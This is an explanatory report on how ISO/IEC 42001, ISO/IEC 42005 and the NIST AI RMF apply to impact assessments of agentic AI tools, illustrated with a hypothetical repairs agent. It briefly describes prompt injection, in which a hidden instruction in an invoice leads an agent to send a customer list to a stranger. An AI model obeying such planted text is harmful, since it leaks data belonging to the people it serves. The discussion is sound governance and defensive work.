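# Impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001: what it must cover before an agentic AI tool is deployed

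## Background: management systems, impact assessment and agentic tools

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organizations manage artificial intelligence (AI). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. Organizations of any size that develop, provide or use AI can adopt it. Those that do must, among many other things, carry out AI system impact assessments, which are formal, documented processes for identifying, evaluating and addressing an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and societies.

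An agentic tool is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling programs, services or accounts, and takes some of those steps without a person individually approving them. The clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 cover AI systems in general and contain no separate rules for agents. An organization therefore has to work out how the general requirements apply to software that can send an email or spend money.

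The main regional editions use the same wording. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is identical to the international text. According to the European edition of ISO's *Information technology* (2023), CEN, the European standards committee, approved that text without modification on 13 March 2026 and gave national bodies until September 2026 to adopt it.

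### What a management-system standard sets

A management system is the set of connected elements (structure, roles, planning, operation) that an organization uses to set policies and objectives, and the processes to achieve them. An AI management system consists of the policies, roles, processes and records that an organization uses to direct its development, provision or use of AI. Like ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security are management system standards. All three share clause numbers, clause titles and core definitions, so a company that already follows one of the other two will find much of ISO/IEC 42001 familiar.

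Requirements of this type govern how an organization works rather than how a product performs. Clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organization to set its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and other clauses require it to apply those criteria, keep records and correct failures. The standard sets no maximum error rate for a chatbot and no test that an agent must pass. Two companies could therefore both conform while running agents of very different reliability, if both followed the required processes but accepted different levels of risk.

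ISO does not issue certificates itself, but separate certification bodies can check an organization's conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 and certify it. The IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), quoting another ISO/IEC standard, formally defines certification as "third-party attestation" about products, processes, systems or persons. To get a certificate, an organization must implement the main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, as IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains. The certificate covers the management system, not the safety of a particular agent.

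### The layout of ISO/IEC 42001

Clauses 1 to 3 contain the scope, references and definitions, and Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. The requirements are based on Plan-Do-Check-Act, a cycle in which an organization plans its processes, runs them, checks the results and acts on what it finds. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), the catalogue page for the standard, names this method but does not assign clauses to its stages. The grouping below is common, though some practitioners count Clause 7 as planning.

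| Clause | Matter | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | Purpose of the AI systems, the organization's roles, interested parties, scope | Plan |
| 5 Leadership | AI policy, responsibilities | Plan |
| 6 Planning | Risk assessment, risk treatment, impact assessment process, objectives | Plan |
| 7 Support | Resources, competence, awareness, documents | Do |
| 8 Operation | Performance of the assessments and treatment that Clause 6 defines | Do |
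| 9 Performance evaluation | Monitoring, internal audit, management review | Check |
| 10 Improvement | Corrective action, continual improvement | Act |

The standard has four annexes. Annex A lists 38 controls, or reference measures, on matters from AI policy to suppliers. An organization may exclude controls, but it must list the ones it has chosen and justify both inclusions and exclusions in a document called the statement of applicability. Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control. Annex C lists possible objectives and sources of risk, and Annex D covers use of the management system in different sectors.

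In ISO and IEC standards, how binding a sentence is depends on its verb. Under the drafting rules in the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Control A.4.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 states that the organization "shall" identify and document the relevant resources for an AI system. Annex B restates the control with "should" and adds that the documentation "can" use data flow diagrams. An auditor could therefore fault an organization that had adopted the control for keeping no record of its resources, but not for lacking a diagram.

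Clauses 4 to 10 and the Annex A controls both use "shall", but the clauses bind every organization that claims conformity, while a control binds only an organization that has selected it. Annex B is labelled "normative", which normally signals binding text, but it consists of guidance. Clause 6.1.3 requires the organization to consider that guidance. The organization does not have to follow it, or to justify in the statement of applicability any parts it sets aside.

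### Impact and risk

ISO/IEC 42001 requires both an AI risk assessment and an impact assessment, which are easy to confuse. The AI risk assessment is wider and includes risks to the organization itself. It rates risks by consequence and likelihood, compares them with the organization's criteria and ranks them for treatment. The impact assessment covers consequences for people and societies.

Suppose a travel company lets an agent handle booking changes. A customer with two reservations writes in to cancel one, and the agent cancels the other. The ticket is non-refundable, and the company keeps its commission. The customer assumes the mistake was theirs and buys a new ticket from the same company, which earns a second commission. Because the standard defines risk as an effect of uncertainty, positive or negative, a risk register limited to the company's money could list the episode as a gain.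 An impact assessment would also cover the harm to the customer, who lost a fare through no fault of their own.

The two assessments overlap more than the example suggests, because Clause 6.1.2 requires the risk assessment to consider consequences for individuals and societies too. But the risk assessment starts from the organization's own AI objectives, so it may miss a harm that affects none of them. The impact assessment starts from the people affected, and the organization then has to consider its results in the risk assessment. In the travel company's case, this is how the managers who decide which risks to treat would learn of the lost fare.

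### The organization's role

Clause 4.1 requires an organization to determine its roles for the AI systems it develops, provides or uses. It may have several roles at once. Broadly, an AI producer designs, develops, tests or deploys a system, an AI provider offers a platform, product or service that uses AI, and an AI customer uses what a provider offers. Customers include individual users. The clause also lists partners, such as companies that integrate systems or supply data, and AI subjects, such as people whose data a system processes.

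The standard applies to any organization that "provides or uses" products or services with AI in them, which includes a company that deploys a bought agent. Such a company is plainly a customer. If it configures the agent, connects it to its own systems and puts it into service, it could reasonably count itself as a producer too, because the list of roles places "AI deployers" among the producers. If it offers the agent to its own customers, it also looks like a provider.

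The choice matters because an organization's roles can determine which requirements and controls apply to it, and to what extent. Controls on managing development data will apply mostly to the vendor. Clause 8.1 requires the buyer to ensure control of relevant external products and services, and control A.10.3 concerns a process for keeping suppliers in line with the buyer's own approach to responsible AI. The vendor cannot do the whole impact assessment for the buyer, partly because it does not know which mailbox the buyer will connect.

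### How an agentic tool works

A language model on its own produces text. An agentic tool surrounds the model with a program that treats some of this text as commands. The program assembles a context containing the user's goal, any standing instructions, a description of the available tools and any earlier results. From this context, the model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a search of a mailbox for "receipt". The program executes the call using whatever credentials it holds, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer, the program reaches a limit or a person stops it.

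Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, are a current example. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. Each dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user opens to it. OpenAI extended dots to its $20-a-month plan on 2 December.

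OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example of the loop. A dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The tool calls might be a search for the receipt, visits to the product page and the policy page, and then a form submission. The user approves the form submission, and the dot makes the earlier calls under permissions the user gave in advance.

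This kind of approval comes after the model chooses a call and before the program executes it, and the rules can differ by type of action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* distinguishes between permission to read information from a connected account and permission to act on the user's behalf. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that subscribers in the United States can use ChatGPT Wallet to approve purchases by dots.

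Two changes since launch matter to an organization that has to assess such a product before deployment. At launch, dots were a beta feature on ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan for large organizations, and were off by default. By 2 December they were on by default, so a company on that plan could have an agentic tool without having decided to deploy one. The model, which chooses the tool's next step, can also change while the product's name stays the same. Dots started on a single model, GPT-6 Astra, and in November OpenAI began routing different tasks to different models, as Forlini reported.

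### Why acting changes the assessment

A tool that only answers questions has effects only through the people who read its answers. If a chatbot gives a clerk the wrong refund deadline, the clerk may catch the error. An assessment of such a tool can therefore concentrate on the quality of the answers and how much people rely on them. An agent that can send email and make payments can send the wrong notice or buy the wrong item before anyone has checked its output.

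Much of the assessment must therefore cover what surrounds the model. For impact purposes, a model with read access to one calendar is a different system from the same model with authority to pay suppliers. An assessor has to know the execution environment, meaning the machine, network, identity, permissions and connected tools with which the agent runs. The assessor also has to know the reachable data, meaning all the data that the agent's credentials and connections let it read, whether or not the task needs them. For example, an agent that needs one receipt may be able to read a whole mailbox.

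An agent also affects a wider range of people, including the recipients of its emails, the sellers it deals with and the colleagues whose meetings it moves, most of whom never chose to use an AI system. Errors also carry forward, because the result of one tool call becomes part of the context for the next. A person who approves only the final step may see a sensible-looking refund request with no sign that the agent picked the wrong receipt three calls earlier. These points are inferences from the general duty to assess the consequences of deploying an AI system, since the standard does not spell them out for agents.

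Agents also read web pages, emails and other material that outsiders have written. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in this material that causes the agent to follow an outsider's instructions. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* calls this type of attack "common and dangerous". If an agent has access to email, a hidden line in an invoice could be enough to make it send a customer list to a stranger.

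### Two companion frameworks

In May 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, as guidance on carrying out these assessments. One clause covers the process, including its timing, responsibilities and approval. Another covers what to document, including the system's purpose, data and models, its deployment environment, the people it affects, its benefits and harms, and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse is use that the developer or provider did not intend but that can result from readily predictable user behaviour. The standard also has an annex on use with ISO/IEC 42001 and an example template. An organization can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without following any of the guidance in ISO/IEC 42005.

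The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, accountability and culture across the organization. Map establishes the context of a particular AI system and identifies its risks, Measure analyses and tracks those risks, and Manage ranks them and allocates resources to deal with them. A note to Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 refers to the framework as a further source on the roles an organization can have over an AI system's life cycle.

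## What ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion guidance require

Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 sets out what an organization must do when it assesses the impact of an AI system, and Clause 8.4 sets out when it must carry out the assessment. Every organization that claims conformity must meet both clauses. Four controls, the guidance on them and a separate guidance standard, ISO/IEC 42005, add detail. This section uses the full text of ISO/IEC 42001 published by the Bureau of Indian Standards.

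An invented example helps show what each provision adds. A housing association plans to let an agent handle repairs in its flats. The agent will read tenants' emails, book contractors and issue purchase orders of up to £500, without a person approving each step.

### The duties in Clause 6.1.4

The organization must define a process for assessing the potential consequences of AI systems for people and societies. The process has to exist apart from any single assessment, so a consultant's one-off study of the repairs agent would not be enough. The duty covers the consequences of developing, providing or using AI, so it applies to the housing association even though it neither builds nor sells AI. The clause does not prescribe a form, scoring scale or method.

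The assessment must cover "individuals or groups of individuals, or both, and societies", so an organization can concentrate on individuals or on groups but must include societies. For a repairs agent, the societal part may take only a few lines, for instance on what happens to small local tradespeople if the agent keeps choosing the same large contractor.

The assessment must determine the potential consequences of the system's deployment, its intended use and its foreseeable misuse. Even when the agent works as planned, tenants who do not use email may wait longer once the association moves staff off the telephone line. Intended use can lead to a faster repair, or to an error such as sending a plumber to mend a fuse box. Foreseeable misuse would include a housing officer asking the agent to search repair emails for signs of subletting.

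ISO/IEC 42001 does not define foreseeable misuse. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 (*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment*, 2025) ties "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to the behaviour of intended users. The housing officer is an intended user of the agent, but a contractor who hides an instruction to it in an invoice is not. Read strictly, the definition would therefore leave prompt injection out of the misuse part of the assessment.

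The wording of Clause 6.1.4 has no such limit, and B.5.5 recommends analysing how "actors" can misuse AI systems, a term broad enough to include outsiders. B.5.3 also suggests recording predictable failures. An assessor can record the hidden instruction as either misuse or a predictable failure, as long as the assessment includes it.

The assessment must also reflect the technical and societal context of the deployment and the jurisdictions that apply to it. For the housing association, the technical context includes its mail system, the contractors' booking platform and the credentials it gives the agent. The societal context includes tenants who are frail or write in a second language. The jurisdictions determine, among other things, how quickly a landlord must repair a broken boiler.

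The organization must document the result of the impact assessment. It can make the result available to relevant interested parties "where appropriate", but it decides who those parties are. The standard gives a tenant no right to see the assessment, although local law may.

Finally, the organization must consider the results in its AI risk assessment. "Consider" is fairly weak, so managers can weigh a finding and still accept the risk. But ISO/IEC 42001's definition of an AI system impact assessment covers identifying, evaluating and *addressing* impacts. The definition in the draft of ISO/IEC 42005 only requires the organization to have "considered" them. A document that only lists harms would not meet the ISO/IEC 42001 definition, though it might meet the draft's.

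### How the results reach risk assessment and treatment

Clause 6.1.2 governs the risk assessment, which rates each risk by its potential consequences and, where applicable, its realistic likelihood. A note allows the organization to use the impact assessment to assess those consequences.

Suppose the impact assessment finds that the repairs agent could mistake a report of a gas smell for a duplicate and close it. That finding identifies the consequence, possible injury or death. The likelihood has to come from elsewhere, such as tests with realistic emails, because Clause 6.1.4 does not require the impact assessment to estimate it, and the guidance in B.5.2 lists it only as something the analysis can include.

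Repeated risk assessments must also be able to produce consistent, valid and comparable results. This requirement applies to the assessment, not the agent, so two assessors with the same test results should reach similar ratings. Agents make this harder because the same email can lead to different tool calls on different runs, so a single successful demonstration is weak evidence for a rating.

Under Clause 6.1.3, the organization then chooses how to treat each risk, determines the controls it needs and compares them with Annex A to check that it has omitted none. It must also identify any necessary controls that Annex A lacks, which will include many controls specific to agents. For example, Annex A contains no rule that sends every message about gas to a person and no limit on what an agent can spend, so the association would have to write both itself.

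Designated managers must then approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk. The clauses on risk and impact require no other approval, so nobody has to sign the impact assessment. If the managers see only a ranked list of risks, they could accept the gas risk as "misclassified ticket, low likelihood" without learning what the misclassification might do to a tenant. An organization can avoid this by attaching the impact assessment to the request for approval. Clause 8.3 then requires the organization to implement the plan and verify that it works.

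### When the organization must assess again

Clause 8.4 requires impact assessments "at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed to occur". The organization must retain the results of every assessment, even after completing a newer one. The standard does not set the interval. A yearly review alone would be too infrequent for agents, which can change soon after launch. Within two months of launching its dots agents, OpenAI changed how they choose among models.

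Clause 8.2, the matching rule for risk assessments, applies when significant changes "are proposed or occur". The difference from Clause 8.4's wording matters if the vendor replaces the agent's model overnight, because nobody at the housing association has proposed the change. Clause 8.2 plainly requires a new risk assessment in that case, but Clause 8.4, read literally, does not require a new impact assessment until the next planned one.

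This may just be a drafting error, and other provisions mostly close the gap. Clause 8.1 requires the organization to review the consequences of unintended changes and mitigate adverse effects where necessary. The new risk assessment must cover consequences for individuals and societies, and an old impact assessment of a different model would be weak evidence of those consequences. An organization that runs agents has good reason to write "proposed or occur" into its own procedure for both assessments.

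Neither clause defines a significant change, but the guidance gives possible examples. Clause 5.4.2 of the ISO/IEC draft lists changes after which an organization should consider reassessment, and B.5.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 adds the level of automation. The table's examples for the repairs agent are inferences.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use or users | Contractors, as well as tenants, can write to the agent |
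| Customer expectations | Tenants come to rely on replies at night |
| Data | The association connects its rent ledger |
| Complexity or type of system | The vendor replaces one model with several |
| Performance | The share of wrong bookings rises |
| Operational environment | The agent moves to a new booking platform |
| Law, contracts, policies, interested parties or locations | The association takes over flats in another country |
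| Level of automation | The spending limit rises from £500 to £5,000 |

In the last example, an administrator edits one number, and the agent can then do ten times as much damage with a single order. A change procedure that covers only software releases would miss this. But the association does not need a complete new assessment whenever a contractor changes its telephone number. The draft lets an organization decide when and to what extent it can reuse or revise an earlier assessment.

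### Controls A.5.2 to A.5.5 and their guidance

The four controls on impact assessment largely repeat Clause 6.1.4. Control A.5.2 requires a process, and A.5.3 requires documented results. A.5.4 requires an assessment of impacts on individuals or groups, and A.5.5 requires the same for societies. The controls add that the process and both assessments must cover the system's whole life cycle, and that the organization must keep the results for a defined period. The life cycle includes retirement, when an agent's account may still have access to tenants' emails if nobody has closed it.

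Much of the practical content is in the guidance. B.5.2 recommends considering whether a system affects people's legal position or life opportunities, their physical or psychological well-being, universal human rights, or societies. A repairs agent can affect the first two more easily than its purpose suggests. A tenant's legal claim may depend on when the landlord learned of a leak, and the agent may be the only reader of the email that reported it.

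B.5.2 also recommends that the organization's procedures cover when to assess, what steps to take, who performs the assessment, whom the system could affect and how the organization can use the result, for example to trigger reviews and approvals. The guidance does not recommend that the assessor be independent of the project. Clause 7.2 requires people whose work affects AI performance to be competent, and Clause 9.2.2 requires audits to be objective and impartial. The manager who wants the repairs agent could therefore conduct its impact assessment without breaching an express rule, though an auditor might ask how the association guarded against overly optimistic answers.

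B.5.4 lists areas of impact on individuals, such as fairness, privacy, safety, financial consequences and accessibility. It also recommends considering the protection needs of children, elderly persons, impaired persons and workers. Workers are easy to overlook in the example because the project documents would probably describe the agent as a service for tenants. The repairs staff will have to deal with its mistakes, and some may lose their jobs. B.5.3 includes employment and staff skilling among the matters to consider documenting.

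B.5.5 covers societal impacts on the environment, the economy, government, health and safety, and norms and culture, and it recommends considering benefits as well as harms. Much of it concerns systems with a wide reach, such as those that spread election misinformation, and a housing association can reasonably deal with that material briefly. The association would have more to write about access to housing services and the possibility that many landlords might adopt the same agent and repeat the same error.

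An organization may already have privacy, safety or security assessments. A note to Clause 6.1.4 allows it to require these as part of its risk management, and B.5.2 recommends checking whether they take AI sufficiently into account. For example, a 2022 privacy assessment of the mail system would describe which employees can open the repairs mailbox, but it would probably not consider an AI agent that opens every message and can forward any of them.

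### What an organization can leave out

An organization can exclude any Annex A control, including the four above, if it states a reason. Clause 6.1.3 gives two possible reasons: the risk assessment does not show a need for the control, or external requirements do not make it mandatory.

An organization can exclude controls, but it cannot skip Clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4 and still conform to ISO/IEC 42001. No sentence in the standard expressly forbids skipping a clause, but the conclusion follows from the text. Both clauses use "shall", the standard defines conformity as the fulfilment of a requirement, and its only provision for exclusions concerns controls. A housing association that excluded control A.5.4 would still have to determine the consequences for individuals under Clause 6.1.4, so the exclusion would remove little more than the explicit reference to the life cycle.

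ISO/IEC 42001 supports a short impact assessment for a minor tool, but it hardly supports skipping the assessment. A note to Clause 4.1 allows an organization's roles to determine which requirements apply and to what extent, and the introduction refers to a risk-based approach that matches the level of control to the particular use. However, Clause 6.1.4 expressly covers "use", which is the smallest role an organization can have.

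The scope of the management system is a much larger loophole. Clause 4.3 lets the organization set the boundaries of its system, as long as it considers its context and the requirements of interested parties and documents the result. A company could limit its AI management system to one product line and use an agent in its personnel department, outside that scope. Clause 6.1.4 would then not apply to that agent. Anyone who relies on a certificate as evidence that a company assesses its agents should read the scope first.

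An organization only has to consider the guidance in Annex B, so it is even easier to set aside. B.1 says that the guidance does not suit every situation and that an organization may define its own way of implementing a control. The standard uses "shall" and "should" inconsistently in two places, but neither affects impact assessment. B.7.6, on data preparation, restates its control with "shall", while control A.6.2.6 in Annex A uses "should" for the minimum content of operation and monitoring.

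### Whether the assessment must come before deployment

Clause 6.1.4 requires an assessment of the consequences of deployment but does not specify when it must take place. The duty to assess before deployment has to come from several provisions together, some of which are weaker than others.

Suppose the housing association turns on its agent on a Monday and finishes the impact assessment that Friday. An auditor would have trouble recording a nonconformity under Clause 6.1.4 alone, because the process exists, the assessment covers the right matters and the result is on file. The auditor could point out that the clause concerns "potential" consequences and that some had already occurred by Friday. That is a fair reading of the clause's purpose, but it does not establish a deadline for the assessment.

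The auditor has stronger support in clause 8.4, which requires an assessment when a significant change is *proposed*, before it is made. Handing tenants' emails to an agent is a significant change in any ordinary sense. The association could answer that a first deployment is not a change to an AI system, because there was no system before it. The clause does not specify what has to be changing, so the auditor's argument is better but not conclusive.

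Control A.6.2.5 contains the only "shall" sentence in the standard that refers to "prior to deployment". It requires the organization to document a deployment plan and ensure that the system meets "appropriate requirements" before it is deployed. An organization can exclude this control, and one that adopts it must still decide which requirements are appropriate. The guidance in B.6.2.5 suggests passed tests, performance targets, user testing and management sign-offs. It also recommends that the plan take into account the impacts on relevant interested parties, which is difficult unless someone has already assessed those impacts.

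B.6.1.3 recommends considering the stages at which to perform impact assessments, the release criteria and the necessary approvals. It concerns the development of AI systems, so it applies more clearly to a buyer that configures the agent and connects it to its own accounts than to one that uses the agent as supplied. B.9.2, on responsible use, also gives "required approvals" as an example of what an organization should settle when deciding whether to use a particular system.

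The clearest guidance on timing is in clause 5.4.2 of the ISO/IEC 42005 draft, which recommends conducting both the risk assessment and the impact assessment before implementing a change that triggers reassessment. This is only guidance, and it concerns reassessment rather than first deployment. However, it would be strange to conduct assessments before changing an agent's calendar access but not before first giving the agent access to anything.

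Assessment before deployment is therefore a well-supported inference from ISO/IEC 42001, not an express requirement. An organization can remove the doubt by making a completed impact assessment a condition of launch in its release criteria. Clause 9.2.1 requires internal audits to check conformity with the organization's own requirements as well as the standard's, so the association's Monday launch would then be a clear nonconformity.

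### The procedure in ISO/IEC 42005

ISO/IEC 42005 sets out a procedure for meeting this duty. The draft text is freely available through clause 5.6, and the contents list ISO released with the final edition in May 2025 gives the titles of the remaining clauses. The account below of timing, scope and responsibilities therefore relies on the draft, whose wording may have changed slightly before publication. The account of thresholds, analysis, approval and review relies on the clause titles, the draft's definitions and related passages of ISO/IEC 42001.

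The organization first documents its assessment process and how that process connects with risk assessment and other impact assessments. It also decides when to assess and in how much detail. The draft allows triage, a short preliminary check to determine which systems need a full assessment. If the organization fully assesses only "high-risk" systems, it should document what counts as high-risk and what triggers the assessment.

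Triage fits awkwardly with ISO/IEC 42001 because Clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4 do not exempt low-risk systems. It is compatible with the standard if the preliminary check is itself a brief impact assessment, as the draft suggests it can be. The check would then have to cover deployment, intended use, foreseeable misuse and context, and the organization would have to keep the result. A form that records only the product's purpose would not meet these requirements. It would also be a poor filter for agents, since "answers repair requests" describes both a harmless chatbot and an agent with a purchasing account. Questions about what the system can change, spend and send would distinguish them.

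The organization then sets the scope of the assessment. The scope can cover a whole AI system or a component that users can use directly, and can describe the organization's role, such as service provider. For interconnected AI systems, clause 5.5 recommends considering whether to perform a single assessment. This matters when one agent hands work to others. If the repairs agent passes invoices to a separate payment agent, the organization could find each agent acceptable in separate assessments and still miss the false invoice that passes between them. A note to the clause adds that changes to one component can affect the impact of the whole system.

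Someone has to be responsible for setting the scope, obtaining resources and documents, liaising with interested parties, reporting the results and establishing approvals and escalations. The draft lists labour representatives, legal staff and security staff among those who can contribute. It also recommends considering people's experience, the relevance of their roles and their access to the necessary information. For an agent, access to information may decide who can do the assessment, because an assessor who cannot see the agent's permissions has to rely on the project team's description of them.

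Clause 5.7 covers thresholds for sensitive uses, restricted uses and impact scales. The draft defines a sensitive use as one that can have a significant adverse impact on individuals, groups or societies, and a restricted use as one that laws, organizational policies or contracts constrain. Deciding how urgently to treat a gas report is a sensitive use. Using the agent for eviction decisions is a restricted use if the vendor's contract prohibits it. A sensible threshold would state what each kind of use requires, such as a full assessment and a senior manager's approval for a sensitive use. It is not clear from the published clause's title whether it recommends this.

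The remaining titles are performing the assessment (5.8), analysing the results (5.9), recording and reporting (5.10), the approval process (5.11), and monitoring and review (5.12). B.5.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 describes a similar sequence, in which the organization identifies sources, events and outcomes, analyses consequences and likelihood, decides what it will accept, treats the rest and communicates the result. The separate approval clause is a useful addition because ISO/IEC 42001 requires approval only of the treatment plan and the residual risk.

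### The headings of the record

Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42005 covers what the organization writes down. The headings in the table come from the contents list of the published edition, and the entries are examples for the repairs agent.

| Clause and heading | Example entry |
|---|---|
| 6.2 Scope of the assessment | The agent, its connected tools and the association's role as user and deployer |
| 6.3 AI system information | It reads email, books repairs and places orders; it must not investigate tenancies |
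| 6.4 Data information and quality | Tenants' emails and the contractor list, with known errors |
| 6.5 Algorithm and model information | The vendor's model and version on the date of assessment |
| 6.6 Deployment environment | Flats in two cities, emails in several languages, a £500 limit |
| 6.7 Relevant interested parties | Tenants and contractors directly; repairs staff and neighbours as well |
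| 6.8 Actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts | Faster repairs; a gas report closed by mistake |
| 6.9 Measures to address harms and benefits | A person reads every message that mentions gas |

Four of the eight headings describe the system and its setting, and they come before any impacts. For an agent, the environment and data entries need the most investigation. The model entry has subheadings on how developers built the algorithm and the model, which a buyer cannot complete from its own records. B.10.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 recommends ensuring that suppliers deliver adequate documentation. If a vendor will not disclose something, the honest entry is that the association does not know, and the risk assessment can treat this as uncertainty.

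An earlier contents list, still visible in the tracked changes of the ISO/IEC draft, gives the heading of 6.8 as "Actual and potential impacts". The final version replaces "potential" with "reasonably foreseeable". Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 still requires an assessment of the *potential* consequences of deployment and intended use, and applies "foreseeable" only to misuse. A team that fills in the newer template could therefore leave out a harm as too remote to foresee, although the binding clause contains no such exclusion. No one can list every possible harm, so the difference matters mostly for rare, severe harms, which an assessor should record even when they seem unlikely.

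B.5.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 mentions human oversight and suggests documenting the processes and tools by which people can avoid negative impacts. None of the clause 6 headings in ISO/IEC 42005 mentions it, though the full text may cover it under another heading. An organization that builds its own form from those headings should add a line for who can stop the agent and how.

### Where the text fits agents poorly

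The detailed lists in ISO/IEC 42001 suit an organization that trains a model and deploys it for a defined task. They omit several factors that determine how much harm an agent can do.

Control A.4.4 requires documentation of the "tooling resources" used for an AI system. The examples in B.4.4 are tools for building the system, including algorithm types, data conditioning tools, optimization methods and aids to model development. They do not include tools that an agent calls, such as the contractors' booking platform on which the repairs agent acts. B.4.5, on computing resources, covers location, processing capacity and environmental impact but does not mention the identity under which a system runs or the permissions it has.

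Control A.4.3 raises a similar problem because it covers data resources "utilized for the AI system", which B.4.2 describes as data used at any stage of the life cycle. The repairs agent may use ten emails a day but have access to fifty thousand. A faithful record under A.4.3 could omit the other 49,990 because they are not yet in use, even though they are the emails an attacker would want.

The security guidance lists three threats specific to AI: data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data), model stealing (copying a model), and model inversion (extracting information about the training data from a trained model). All three target the model or its data. Prompt injection, which uses a working model to misdirect the agent's actions, does not appear in the standard.

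The guidance on failures and oversight is also written for systems that produce outputs rather than take actions. B.6.2.7 suggests a rollback plan for the AI system, but restoring an earlier version of an agent does not recall the emails it has sent. B.9.3 suggests having people check outputs and override decisions, which is too late if the agent has already placed an order. The examples of log content in B.6.2.8 include the time of use, the production data and outputs outside the intended range, but not the sequence of tool calls, which an investigator would need to work out why an agent sent a plumber to the wrong flat.

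A defender of the standard could fairly reply that most of its lists are open-ended, with phrases such as "can include, but are not limited to", and that B.1 invites organizations to extend the guidance. B.6.2.6 recommends identifying the AI-specific security threats to the organization's own systems. It also mentions success rates in achieving tasks, which suit agents well as a measure. B.5.2 recommends looking at the level of automation and the functionality of the overall system, and Annex C lists "level of automation" and "complexity of environment" among its sources of risk. Clause 6.1.4, which no organization can exclude, requires attention to the specific technical context, which for the repairs agent would almost certainly include its ability to spend money.

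ISO/IEC 42001 applies to agents. It does not exempt an organization from examining permissions, reachable data or prompt injection, and its general duty to assess impacts is difficult to meet without doing so. However, a team could complete every entry suggested in Annex B without recording what the agent's credentials allow. An auditor who noticed the omission would have no specific line to cite and would have to argue from a general phrase in Clause 6.1.4, "technical and societal context". Annex C would be of limited help because it is "informative" and contains no requirements.

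Organizations can add the missing entries to their assessment forms. A form for agents should cover the tools the agent can call, the identity and permissions it uses, the data it can reach, the outsiders whose text it reads, the actions it cannot undo, and the points at which a person approves a step. ISO/IEC 42001 does not list these items, which are inferences from its requirement to determine consequences in context.

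### Revisions and new documents in 2026

ISO's list of AI projects in June 2026 included no revision or amendment of ISO/IEC 42001, and no title in it mentioned agents. Several projects on the list are relevant to the gaps, though their titles do not show how far they will cover tool calls or permissions. ISO/IEC 42003, still at an early stage, will give guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001 and would be a natural place for advice on agents. ISO/IEC 42105 on human oversight and ISO/IEC 24970 on logging had reached final draft. Other projects in preparation cover risks in generative AI, red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) and the data that AI incident reports should contain.

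The *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the committee responsible for these standards, lists data management for agentic AI among one working group's topics for the next 12 months. Another group expects to identify potential projects on AI agents within 36 months. The group behind ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42005 plans to assess a "possible revision" of its existing work within the same 36 months, but the plan gives no date for a revision.

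A different committee, the one on distributed ledgers (the technology behind blockchains), has proposed a governance framework for managing "agent trustworthiness". ISO (2026) circulated the proposal among its new work items for August 2026. The title does not make clear whether the framework covers AI agents in general or only software that acts on such ledgers. The proposal was still at the ballot stage and has a 36-month development track, so it is unlikely to help an organization that deploys an agent before 2029.

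## How the steps of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework correspond

An organization that already uses the NIST AI Risk Management Framework can reuse much of its work for ISO/IEC 42001. The two overlap most in how they describe an AI system's purpose and context. They correspond less closely on outside tools, security and the decision to deploy, which matter a great deal for an agent.

The framework's four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) are divided into categories, such as MAP 4, and then subcategories, such as MAP 4.1. The 72 subcategories describe outcomes, such as the organization having documented the likelihood of each impact. In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), Govern applies to all of an organization's risk management, while the other functions can apply to one system at one stage of its life cycle. An assessment of a single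 agent therefore consists mostly of Map, Measure and Manage steps.

### Where the crosswalks come from

A crosswalk is a table showing which parts of one framework correspond to which parts of another. NIST hosts crosswalks for ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42005, but other organizations wrote them. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists Microsoft as the provider of the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk and INCITS/AI, a US committee on AI standards, as the provider of the ISO/IEC 42005 crosswalk.

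Both crosswalks use drafts of the ISO standards. The ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk that NIST hosts refers to the final draft, the last stage before publication. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* refers to the earlier draft international standard, even though its listing dates from August 2025, three months after the standard was published. Clause numbers and titles in either crosswalk could differ from the published text, so an assessor should check them before citing them in a record.

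Microsoft's crosswalk has entries for all 72 subcategories, while the one from INCITS/AI covers only the 19 categories. Microsoft cites the guidance in Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001, not the controls in Annex A. The numbers in the two annexes match, so B.10.3 is the guidance for control A.10.3. But for 34 of the 72 subcategories, Microsoft lists only Annex B guidance and no binding clause. In many of those cases, an organization could exclude the matching control and still conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without achieving the NIST outcome.

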